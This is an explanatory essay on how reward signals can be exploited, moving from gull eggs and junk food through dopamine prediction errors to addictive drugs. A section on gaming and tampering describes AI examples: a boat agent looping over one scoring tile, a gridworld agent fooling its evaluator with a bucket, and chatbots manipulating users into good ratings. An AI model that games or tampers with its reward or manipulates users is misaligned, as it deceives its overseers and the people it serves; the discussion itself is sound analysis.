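# From supernormal stimuli to drugs to electrodes: where exploiting reward becomes tampering with it

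## What is a reward signal, and how can it be exploited?

Animals repeat what has brought them reward. Food, water, warmth and sex can all be rewarding, and getting them usually also helps an animal survive or reproduce. But something can be rewarding without helping in either way. A bird will leave its own eggs to sit on an oversized model of one. People take cocaine, which prolongs the action of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. A rat presses a lever that sends current through an electrode in its brain, and it often keeps pressing when it could eat or mate instead.

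In all three cases, an animal gets reward from something that does it no good, but the reward is produced in different ways. The bird is responding to an object in front of it, with eyes and a brain that work as they always have, while the rat's lever is rewarding only because of the wire in its brain. Somewhere between these two cases, exploiting the causes of reward becomes tampering with the reward signal, but it is not obvious where. Cocaine is hard to place because it comes from a plant, so a person can find it in the world like any food, but its action on the brain is more like the wire's.

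### From the world to behaviour

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish rewards, which are objects or events such as a piece of cheese, from reward signals, which neurons produce in response. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The field's standard diagram places the "critic" that issues this score in the environment, outside the learner. Singh and colleagues argue that this is misleading for animals, because an animal's critic is part of its own anatomy. The critic's output depends on both sensory input and the state of the body, so the same food rewards a hungry animal more than a full one.

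A more general name for the critic is the evaluator: the circuitry, or in a program the code, that turns sensed information into a reward signal. The reward signal is the internal signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. In mammals it consists largely of brief rises in dopamine. In order, the pieces make a chain:

state of the world → senses → evaluator → reward signal → learning → behaviour

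Suppose a monkey finds a tree of ripe figs. When it eats one, sugar reaches its tongue, the evaluator responds to the taste, and dopamine rises. This strengthens the connections that led the monkey to the tree, so it comes back the next day. The chain is a loop, because each visit leaves fewer figs for the next.

Natural selection shaped the evaluator. Singh and colleagues treat this as a search for the reward function that produces the most successful learner, given a measure of reproductive success and a range of environments. That function need not reward only food and mating. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues think it likely that evolution made exploring rewarding because exploring contributed to reproductive success. The evaluator responds to things that used to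 accompany reproductive success and cannot detect that success directly.

The three cases enter the chain at different points. The model egg enters at the start, as an odd object placed in the world. The bird's eyes register its size correctly, and the evaluator responds by its usual rule, only more strongly. (This assumes that sitting on eggs is rewarding to the bird, not just a response triggered by the sight of an egg.) Cocaine acts on the reward signal. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) explains that neurons normally clear released dopamine from the gap between cells, but cocaine blocks this reuptake, so the dopamine stays there. The electrode also acts on the signal, but one step earlier. Its current fires neurons that would otherwise fire only in response to the senses and the evaluator.

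### Learning from surprise

How much an animal learns from a reward depends on how much it expected that reward. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, give much of the credit for this insight to Leon Kamin's experiments of the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a sound with the light, and food still follows. Although the rat repeatedly hears the sound just before food, it learns nothing about the sound, because the light already fully predicted the food. This effect, called blocking, rules out the theory that animals link any events that happen close together in time.

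Redish gives a more everyday example. If you put money in a soda machine and get two sodas, you will be more willing to use that machine again, and if you get nothing, you will be less willing. If you get the one soda you paid for, your willingness doesn't change, even though you enjoy the soda just as much.

The quantity that matters is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built an algorithm around it, temporal difference learning, which uses this formula:

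error = reward + discounted next value − current value

In symbols, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The value V of a situation is the total reward that the learner expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of the error δ, set by the learning rate, to its old estimate V(s) (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Because the error includes the value of the next situation, a step that brings no reward but leads somewhere more promising than expected still produces a positive error.

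For example, suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and is always followed by a drop of juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The value of the moment before the light stays at 0 because no earlier cue predicts the light.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
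| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.969 |

The juice is the same on every trial, but the error it produces halves each time, approaching zero, while the error at the light rises towards 1. If no juice comes on the sixth trial, the error when it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.969 = −0.969.

### What dopamine neurons do

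*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares this arithmetic with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice produced none. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due, even though this was more than a second after the light and no other cue marked the time. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded to rewards in this way. They responded the same way to juice and to a morsel of apple, which is consistent with a signal that carries a single number.

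Even a close resemblance does not prove that dopamine causes learning. Better evidence came later from optogenetics, a technique that lets experimenters switch chosen neurons on with light. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a blocking experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats. The rats learned about the redundant cue, which they would otherwise have ignored. Other groups found that silencing the neurons has the effect of a negative error. The Steinberg result also shows, on a small scale, how a reward signal can be exploited. The experimenters supplied the signal themselves, and the rats learned as if the food had improved when it had not.

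In the algorithm, the reward r and the error δ are separate numbers, and δ strengthens behaviour. The dopamine burst resembles δ. So if a mammal's "reward signal" means the signal that strengthens behaviour, it already has expectation subtracted from it, and a meal that the animal fully expects hardly changes it.

Researchers disagree about how well the theory will last. Dopamine neurons differ according to where they project, and many show nothing like a prediction error; the pattern is clearest in those that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. In 2013 researchers found dopamine ramping up as animals approached a reward they fully expected, which the standard model rules out, though a small change to the model can accommodate it. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*,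 found that dopamine is also critical to learning that involves no reward at all, which is harder to accommodate. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account greatly or to abandon it, whereas *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* concludes that recent work has complicated the account without overturning it. Locating the three cases on the chain requires only the weaker claim that brief changes in dopamine alter what an animal learns to do, which the optogenetic experiments support whichever theory is right.

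### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024) offer a rival account in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They argue that dopamine supplies incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on an animal. They call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not be conscious, and distinguish it from liking, the pleasure of having the reward.

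Experimenters can measure liking separately from the pursuit of reward because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord, yet when sugar solution ran into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no sign of liking it more. In a human experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said that both were placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

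The two accounts differ over when dopamine affects behaviour. If dopamine teaches, a burst changes what the animal does on later occasions, whereas if it confers incentive salience, the burst immediately changes how hard the animal pursues something. Dopamine could do both. The dopamine-depleted rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste after it had been paired with illness, which is evidence against the view that all learning about value depends on dopamine.

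*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cautions that wanting normally follows from how rewarding a thing is, and that the cases where wanting and liking diverge often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is a good reason not to assume that they diverge in everyday life, but it matters less here because two of the three cases, drugs and electrodes, are artificial interference with dopamine. A rat that presses a lever for hours may get little pleasure from it, and pleasure is a poor explanation for why it keeps pressing.

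### Learners with no idea of reward

A learner doesn't need to know that reward signals exist in order to learn from one. When the signal arrives, it strengthens whatever produced the recent behaviour. Edward Thorndike's cats, for example, learned to solve puzzles by trial and error without understanding how their own brains worked.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes this point about artificial learners. When you eat a slice of pizza with friends, the taste sets off reward in your brain, which makes the thoughts that led you there more likely to recur. Those were mostly thoughts about your friends and about the pizza shop being nearby, not about reward. Likewise, if a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts away some trash, the training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and carrying trash. Turner argues that if the robot later works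 out what the button does, it will have no particular reason to seize the button.

Turner adds an exception that is important for the rat. A learner that hits the button by accident early on will become more likely to hit it again, and can end up triggering its own reward signal without a plan or any concept of reward. A learner whose behaviour is shaped by reward, but which has no representation of reward, is a non-modelling learner. Any definition of tampering that requires knowledge or intent will exclude it.

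We can infer only so much from a simple training rule. *when is reward ever the optimization target* points out that an algorithm with no concept of reward can still train a program that models reward and pursues it. Turner's argument about what reward does to a learner does not settle what the learner becomes.

For learners that do reflect, *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares a reward signal to an image on the retina. The image is evidence about how far away an object is, and the signal is evidence about how good something is. A manufactured signal is then like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning its source. A non-modelling learner can't discount a false signal, so it learns from it exactly as it would from a true one.

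### Gaming and tampering

Artificial intelligence researchers distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, a system gets unintended reward from an evaluator that still works as its makers built it. In reward tampering, the system gets reward by interfering with the process that produces the reward signal. "Wireheading", a term from the electrode experiments, is a looser name for tampering.

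Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, draw much the same contrast. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments, includes a clear example of gaming, in which a program steers a boat round a track. The program earns 3 points for each arrow tile it enters in the right direction, and it can collect them for ever by moving back and forth over a single tile. This is gaming because the scoring code still works perfectly, whereas a program that rewrote the code would be tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, class both the rat's electrode and pleasure-giving drugs as tampering.

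Gaming and tampering are hard to tell apart when the exploit changes what the evaluator observes. In another of the gridworlds, a program that is supposed to water tomatoes can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with Leike as first author, classes this as gaming. A year later, Leike and colleagues listed interference with the evaluator's observations under tampering, as do Everitt and colleagues. Chatbots that learn to manipulate users into giving good ratings are similarly hard to classify. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls this "gaming" but grants that the mathematics would allow either description. The model egg is hard to classify too, because it is both an ordinary object in the world and a false input to the bird's evaluator.

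## What do supernormal stimuli and junk food exploit?

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, discovered that oversized eggs have this effect by making objects and watching how animals responded to them. Junk food is often called a supernormal stimulus too. Some of it is, but much of it works differently from a plaster egg because it contains real sugar.

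### Eggs and beaks

An innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, as the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen explained in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), and the animal ignores the rest, even those it can plainly see. Gulls, for example, will sit on almost any rounded object. Herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally, though for some reason they threw red ones out of the nest. When Tinbergen offered a red wooden egg of the normal shape, the gull repeatedly began to sit and then got up to peck at it. If it managed to sit down, it responded to the feel of the egg rather than its color and settled.

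In the 1950s and 1960s, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. Some had unusual patterns, and others were square, flat or gigantic. He placed an egg beside the nest and watched whether the bird would roll it back in. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports, without giving figures, that gulls left flat eggs and did not care for square ones, but went to great lengths to retrieve a big egg, even a square one with rounded corners. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, in *Supernormal Stimuli*, describes other birds that lay small, pale blue, speckled eggs but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots.

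The best-known beak experiment used herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill until the parent regurgitates food. In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at an object that looked hardly anything like a head, a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip.

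Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod again on a related species. One experiment used 31 chicks from an incubator, on average 23 hours old, that had never seen a parent. Each chick saw three objects in random order: a card model of a gull's head in profile, the banded rod, and a card model of the head from below. Ross-Smith included the third object to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from underneath, where the spot looks long and narrow. Chicks pecked the rod faster than the bill, but Ross-Smith found little support for this explanation. The explanation also doesn't account for the rod's white bands, or for why chicks of other gull species respond to such rods although their parents have no red spot.

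Ross-Smith suggests instead that the rod looks like food. Earthworms are thin, reddish and ringed, and chicks given a choice of foods tended to pick items with the rod's features. An earlier study had found that chicks call to model heads but stay fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods, which makes sense if they take the rod for food. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the rod excites the chick's nervous system for no adaptive reason. The rod may therefore be an exaggerated worm, or not an exaggeration of anything, so it isn't safe to describe it as an exaggerated beak.

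Parts of the original gull work are also less reliable than their fame suggests. *Tinbergen revisited* (Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) revisits Tinbergen's study of the spot's colour. In the original data, chicks pecked a black spot more than the red one. This does not affect the result with the rod.

These experiments do not show that the responses are rewarding, since a day-old chick pecks at the rod before it has had much time to learn from reward. Most of the evidence that exaggerated cues also raise the reward signal comes from studies of food.

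### Why the response overshoots

Psychologists have found a learned version of the same effect, called peak shift. Suppose a rat gets food for responding to one tone and nothing for responding to a lower one. When the experimenter later plays a range of tones, the rat responds most to a new tone a little higher than the one that earned food.

The usual explanation is that both lessons spread to similar tones. Food at 10 creates a tendency to respond, which weakens with distance from 10. Getting nothing at 8 creates a tendency to hold back, which weakens with distance from 8. The rat's behaviour reflects the difference between them. With bell curves of the same width, and a tendency to hold back that is 0.8 times as strong at its peak, the response to pitch x might be

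response = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.8 exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

| Pitch | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

(The numbers are invented, and rounding causes the small discrepancy at pitch 9.) From pitch 10 to pitch 11, the tendency to respond drops by 0.12, but the tendency to hold back drops by about twice as much, so the rat responds more to pitch 11. If the unrewarded tone had been at pitch 2, too far away to matter, the peak would have stayed at 10.

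Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments of this kind on animals from insects to humans. They concluded that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle, even though peak shift comes from training and responses to supernormal stimuli are inherited. They also found that when a change only rearranges the stimulation reaching the senses, as a change of colour does, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus and are not much stronger there than to the familiar stimulus itself. When the change makes the stimulation more intense, responses often keep rising.

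The egg fits this pattern if size counts as intensity. If gulls that sat on pebbles instead of eggs left fewer young, and so did gulls that neglected their largest eggs, selection would favour a stronger response to larger objects. Sitting on the largest egg-shaped object within reach works as long as that object is a real egg. Nothing would favour a limit on the response, because gulls never encountered eggs the size of a football and so never lost a breeding season to one.

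Some fish seem to follow a rule like this when they choose a home. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* reports tests on a cichlid that lives in empty snail shells. The researchers printed replica shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average. The most common pattern was a preference that kept rising up to the most extreme shells offered. Real shells that extreme are hard to find, so the fish rarely get to act on this preference. Because the snails are dead, the shells also cannot evolve in response to it, unlike a peacock's tail, which can evolve in response to the preferences of peahens.

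This explains why an overshoot is possible, but not which features will show one. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, 35 of 46 newly hatched domestic chicks that made a choice went first to the larger object. In a second experiment, with different objects, 24 went first to the smaller ones and 16 to the larger, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers also disagree about how far natural selection favoured the overshoot. An animal may benefit from preferring slightly exaggerated cues if missing a good thing does more harm than chasing a bad one, or the preference may be a side effect of how its senses work that appears only when an experimenter presents an exaggerated cue.

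### False cues and intense real ones

A plaster egg has the shape and size that gulls respond to, but it can't hatch. Saccharin tastes sweet, which usually means sugar, but it supplies no energy. In both cases the animal detects a false cue, a feature without the benefit that used to come with it.

Ordinary cola, by contrast, gets its sweetness from sugar, which supplies all the calories that the taste suggests. The cause of the reward is therefore real, though unusually intense. A starving person could survive longer by drinking ordinary cola, but not by drinking diet cola, which has practically no calories. If ordinary cola does harm, it is because the drinker already has plenty of energy or because so much sugar arrives so quickly and so often.

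Writers on supernormal stimuli often don't distinguish between these cases. Barrett moves straight from plaster eggs to sugary drinks and French fries. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (Cassidy and Tong, 2017) defines a "superstimulus" broadly enough to cover both cases, as a concentration of engaging features that is new in evolutionary terms and gets a stronger response than the natural thing. Its example is Steven Pinker's strawberry cheesecake, which combines the sweetness of ripe fruit, the creaminess of fats from nuts and meat, and the coolness of fresh water. But the sugar and fat in a cheesecake are real. Only the coolness is much of a deception, since cheesecake is a poor source of water.

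The distinction matters for tampering because a false cue gives the evaluator misleading evidence, as the bucket did in the tomato-watering gridworld, while sugar gives it accurate evidence of an extreme situation. A single food can do both, and many soft drinks now contain both sugar and artificial sweeteners.

### Taste and the gut

Whether sweetness is a false cue depends on what the evaluator responds to. Experiments on mice that cannot taste sweetness show that sugar's reward doesn't come from sweet taste alone. If it did, the brain would find saccharin as rewarding as sugar.

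In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice without a working copy of *Trpm5*, a gene that taste cells need to signal sweetness. Sugar water and plain water should taste much the same to these mice, but they came to prefer sucrose (table sugar) because of its calories. Drinking it released dopamine in their ventral striatum, the region that contains the nucleus accumbens, and single neurons there responded to calories independently of taste. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, produced neither the preference nor the dopamine response. Nutrients must therefore have a route to the reward signal that begins after swallowing.

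This second route is slower, and the animal has to learn from it. *Dietary sugars*, a review of how the body detects sugar, notes that the mice did not prefer sucrose at first and came to prefer it only by experiencing its effects. In another study, mice of this kind learned during 24-hour tests to prefer glucose but not fructose, the other half of the sucrose molecule. So the gut route, whatever combination of gut, liver and brain it involves, responds to particular nutrients and not just to total calories.

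A later experiment found some of the neurons involved in preferring sugar to a calorie-free sweetener. Researchers gave sweet-blind mice sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days, and then let them choose a side. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that two control groups chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. Mice that had also lost a set of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger, chose it 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. Only one of the two comparisons with the controls was statistically significant, but the strength of the mice's preference also correlated with the activity of their dopamine neurons.

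Taste still matters. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, mice on a high-fat diet could also eat a ball of chocolate food. Normal mice ate 9 kilocalories of the chocolate a day, and their total daily intake rose from 16 to 18. Mice without *Trpm5* ate only 3 kilocalories of it, and their total stayed at 13. They still ate for energy, but the addition of a tasty food didn't make them eat more.

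Taste gives the evaluator a quick estimate of a food's value, and the gut checks that estimate later. Saccharin tastes good but fails the check, whereas sugar passes it, so an animal eating sugar gets no bad surprise to teach it to eat less.

Hunger and fullness also control intake. Cassidy and Tong report that hungry mice respond more to food, amphetamine and cocaine, while leptin, a hormone that signals stored fat, makes animals less inclined to seek these drugs. This control usually works. A laboratory mouse can eat plain chow all its life and stay at a normal weight, but it gets fat on a diet high in both fat and carbohydrate. Cassidy and Tong hypothesize that rich food overrides the feedback, and they call for research into how this would happen.

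### What engineered food does to people

Much of the research on people concerns ultra-processed food, a term from NOVA, a Brazilian system that sorts food by how processed it is. Lustig (2025), in *The battle over "food addiction"*, explains its four classes with an apple: the fruit from the tree, apple slices, apple sauce, and a fast-food apple pie. The classes are crude, since some processing, such as adding iodised salt to bread, is good for people.

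Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, tested whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They got ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for two weeks, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals on offer had the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate about 508 kilocalories a day more and gained 0.9 kilograms on average, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kilograms.

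That is a large effect, and because the researchers assigned the diets, hungrier people choosing worse food can't explain it. It is less clear that reward caused it. The participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, but they ate them faster. The researchers had also matched the fibre partly by dissolving it in drinks, so the solid food in the ultra-processed meals had more calories per bite. People may have overeaten because they felt full too late, without an unusually large reward signal.

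Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring reward in *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*. People in a brain scanner bid money for snacks that were mainly fat, mainly carbohydrate, or a mixture of the two. They bid more for the mixtures, even though the researchers had matched the snacks for calories, familiarity and liking. The mixtures also produced a stronger response in the striatum than the separate effects of fat and carbohydrate would predict. Few wild foods are rich in both, as doughnuts are, so natural selection may never have acted on the response to these two real causes of reward together.

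Fat appears to matter less in other brain scans. Lustig describes a milkshake experiment in which extra sugar raised activity in several brain regions linked to taste and reward, while extra fat did not raise it further. Both results can be right, since tasting a milkshake and bidding on a snack are different tasks, but they don't settle whether the combination matters more than the sugar.

*Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Valerie Darcey and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in dopamine in the striatum after people drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar (p = 0.62). Supporters of the comparison with drugs would expect such rich food to cause a large release. The study scanned 50 healthy young adults, from lean to severely obese, using a radioactive tracer that dopamine displaces from its receptors. Researchers have used this method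 for years to detect the effects of addictive drugs. Some people's dopamine seemed to rise and others' to fall, and the differences had no significant relation to body fat.

The milkshake may still have raised dopamine. This kind of scan averages over many minutes, so it could miss a burst lasting less than a second. If the burst signals prediction error, it should also be small in people who know what a milkshake tastes like, and any burst at the first sip would have come before the measurement period. But the result counts against the stronger claim that such food floods the brain with dopamine in the way cocaine does, because a method that detects dopamine increases from drugs should have detected that too.

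### The food addiction dispute

Lustig acknowledges that he has a side in this dispute, since he belongs to a group that wants the World Health Organization and the American Psychiatric Association to recognise food addiction. Few people binge on apples, and the case for recognition now focuses on certain processed products rather than food in general. The proposal is that purifying ingredients, mixing them and removing the fibre makes some products addictive, partly because the body absorbs them so fast. Absorption speed is also part of why smoking crack is more addictive than chewing coca leaves.

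Some of the strongest evidence comes from rats. Nicole Avena and colleagues at Princeton reported in 2008 that rats given sugar binge on it, show withdrawal and craving, and react more strongly to drugs of abuse. In one much-quoted study, rats found sweetness more rewarding than cocaine. Many people, especially obese children, score as addicted on a questionnaire called the Yale Food Addiction Scale. Withdrawal is harder to establish in humans. Lustig thinks the evidence for it is adequate but grants that proving it "remains a priority". Proof of withdrawal also matters less than it used to, because psychiatrists' diagnostic manual has classed gambling as an addiction since 2013, although gambling involves no drug to withdraw from.

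Opponents accept that some people eat compulsively, but they object to blaming a substance. The European group NeuroFAST argues that no particular food or ingredient, caffeine aside, has been shown to cause addiction in humans, and prefers the term "eating addiction". Johannes Hebebrand defended this view in a published debate in 2021 against Ashley Gearhardt, who had led the work on the Yale scale. Gearhardt answered that looking for an ingredient to blame is a mistake, because the product as a whole delivers the unnatural reward. Lustig points out that the choice of term affects whether people blame the food industry or the eater. It also affects treatment, because someone with a food addiction would have to give up certain foods, whereas therapists who treat binge eating generally avoid forbidding any.

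Harb and Almeida (2014), in *Pavlovian conditioning and cross-sensitization studies*, used mice to test whether overeating is a form of addiction. Mice given morphine repeatedly run around more after each dose. If overeating changes the brain in the same way, fat mice should react more strongly to the drug. But mice of very different weights, after months on different diets, ran around a similar amount. Mice previously given morphine also drank no more sugar water than others, whether hungry or full. Some mice were strongly drawn to a light that predicted food, a trait that other researchers have linked to drug addiction. These mice ate no more fatty food than the rest and gained no more weight.

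This is good evidence that getting fat and getting addicted are different processes. It is weaker evidence against sugar addiction, because the Princeton rats had sugar only at intervals and learned to binge, while Harb and Almeida's mice grew fat on food that was always available. Lustig similarly points out that some people who meet the criteria for food addiction have a normal weight, so weight is a poor measure of it.

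Lustig holds that fructose is the part of sucrose that drives reward and addiction, citing evidence that it does not suppress the hunger hormone ghrelin and leads to more bingeing than glucose. The sweet-blind mice are a more awkward problem for this claim, because they learned to like glucose and not fructose. Fructose could still act through its taste, since it is sweeter than glucose, but that would make it a powerful taste stimulus and give no reason to think it acts on the brain like a drug.

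The dispute is about effects on the eater, such as craving, loss of control and withdrawal. How the food reaches the reward signal is a separate question. Gambling can be addictive even though nothing enters the gambler's body, and a doughnut could be addictive while acting only through the tongue and gut.

Caffeine, the exception that NeuroFAST allows, works differently. It blocks brain receptors for adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleepiness. Soft-drink makers say they add caffeine for flavour, but only 8 per cent of regular cola drinkers could detect it in a blind comparison.

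## What do addictive drugs do to the reward signal?

Nicotine, heroin and cocaine bind to different molecules in the brain, but all three raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Volkow and Morales (2015) attribute the initial reward from drugs to surges of dopamine there that exceed the normal range. The user can trigger these surges without eating, drinking or mating. The drug reaches the brain through the blood and enters the chain from world to behaviour after the senses, at a point that depends on the drug.

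### Three points of entry

Nicotine activates dopamine neurons directly, through their receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The neurons then fire even if the animal has sensed nothing good, much as they would if an electrode stimulated them.

Opioids such as morphine and heroin work less directly. They quieten neighbouring neurons that normally hold the dopamine neurons back, so the dopamine neurons fire more. Cannabis and some tranquillisers have a similar effect. Opioids probably also change how much the user likes the experience. They activate the mu-opioid receptor, which Redish, in the 2021 chapter on addiction, links to pleasure in mammals.

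Cocaine blocks the reuptake of dopamine after neurons release it, so the dopamine acts for longer. This includes the background dopamine that neurons release even when nothing in particular has happened to the animal. The extra dopamine also slows the neurons' firing by acting on receptors on the neurons themselves. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, contrast this inhibition with the effect of nicotine, which strengthens the neurons' bursts.

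| Drug | Where it acts | Do dopamine neurons fire more? |
|---|---|---|
| Morphine, heroin | On neurons that inhibit the dopamine neurons | Yes |
| Nicotine | On the dopamine neurons | Yes |
| Cocaine | On the clearance of dopamine after its release | No, they fire less |

Drugs therefore don't all belong on one step between the plaster egg and the electrode, and the order of even these three isn't obvious. Cocaine could be ranked as the most direct interference because it acts latest in the chain, but it also leaves more of the normal cause in place. If someone on cocaine eats a ripe fig, the fig still causes any burst of dopamine, and the drug only makes the dopamine last. Nicotine acts earlier, but it can make the neurons fire when there is no fig.

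Nicotine can also make animals work harder for cues associated with ordinary rewards. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* (Leonard, Elam and colleagues, 2025) found that nicotine did not change how much mice worked for sugar, even across a hundredfold range of doses. But when the mice worked mostly for cues that had accompanied sugar, and only occasionally got the sugar itself, nicotine made them work harder, at least those that had been responding slowly. This may help explain why so many people smoke even though nicotine by itself is a fairly weak reward, since smokers get it along with cues such as the taste of smoke, coffee and company.

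### An error that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary learning, the prediction error shrinks as the animal comes to expect the reward. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what would happen if a drug supplied some of the error itself, regardless of what the animal expected. The formula for the error becomes

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

R is the ordinary reward from the drug, and V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the situations before and after the drug. The factor γᵈ discounts for a delay of length d. The new term, D, is the dopamine that the drug adds chemically. "Max" means the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so the error can never fall below D. The learner then updates V(s) as in ordinary temporal difference learning.

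(Redish writes that the formula reduces to the ordinary one when D is zero. Read literally it doesn't, because an error that cannot fall below zero can never be negative. It makes more sense to apply this formula only to steps that involve a drug and to keep the ordinary one for everything else.)

Suppose food and the drug each bring an ordinary reward of 1, and the drug adds a D of 0.2. The learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and nothing else of value follows.

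| Trial | Error with food | Value of food afterwards | Error with drug | Value of drug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.66 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.66 |

For the first ten trials, the values of food and the drug differ little. Then the value of food levels off at 1, while the value of the drug keeps rising by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on every trial.

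This depends entirely on the "max". Without it, the drug's value would settle at 1.2, where the error would be 1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the drug would be as good as a slightly larger meal. The model is distinctive because it assumes that an animal cannot learn to expect the part of the dopamine that comes from the drug's chemistry.

Redish ran simulations in which the learner chose between a drug and some other reward. The drug's D was only 0.025, against an ordinary reward of 1, but the learner chose the drug more often as it gained experience. It could still choose the other reward over the drug if that reward was large enough. When Redish raised the cost of each choice, the learner cut back on natural rewards about twice as steeply as on drugs.

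People with addictions also respond to prices and alternatives, though less than one might hope. In experiments, cocaine users choose the drug less often when they are offered more money instead. Some treatment programmes give patients vouchers for staying off drugs, and these programmes work, but not for everyone. In Redish's model, vouchers should work best early in an addiction, before the drug's value has climbed too far.

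Redish called it "highly unlikely" that the drug's value grows for ever, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. In another version of the simulation, each dose cut the effect of all later rewards, including natural ones, by 1 per cent. With the numbers in the table, this would stop the drug's value at about 2.6. The rest of the behaviour stayed much the same, so the model works without infinite values, though it still needs an error that persists after the animal has learned what to expect.

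### Does blocking still happen with cocaine?

The blocking effect that Kamin found with a light and a sound is a good test of this assumption. Redish's formula always gives an error of at least D when the reward is cocaine instead of food, so a rat should learn about a second cue no matter how well the first one predicts the drug.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, and blocking still occurred. The rats evidently expected the cocaine well enough not to learn about a redundant cue.

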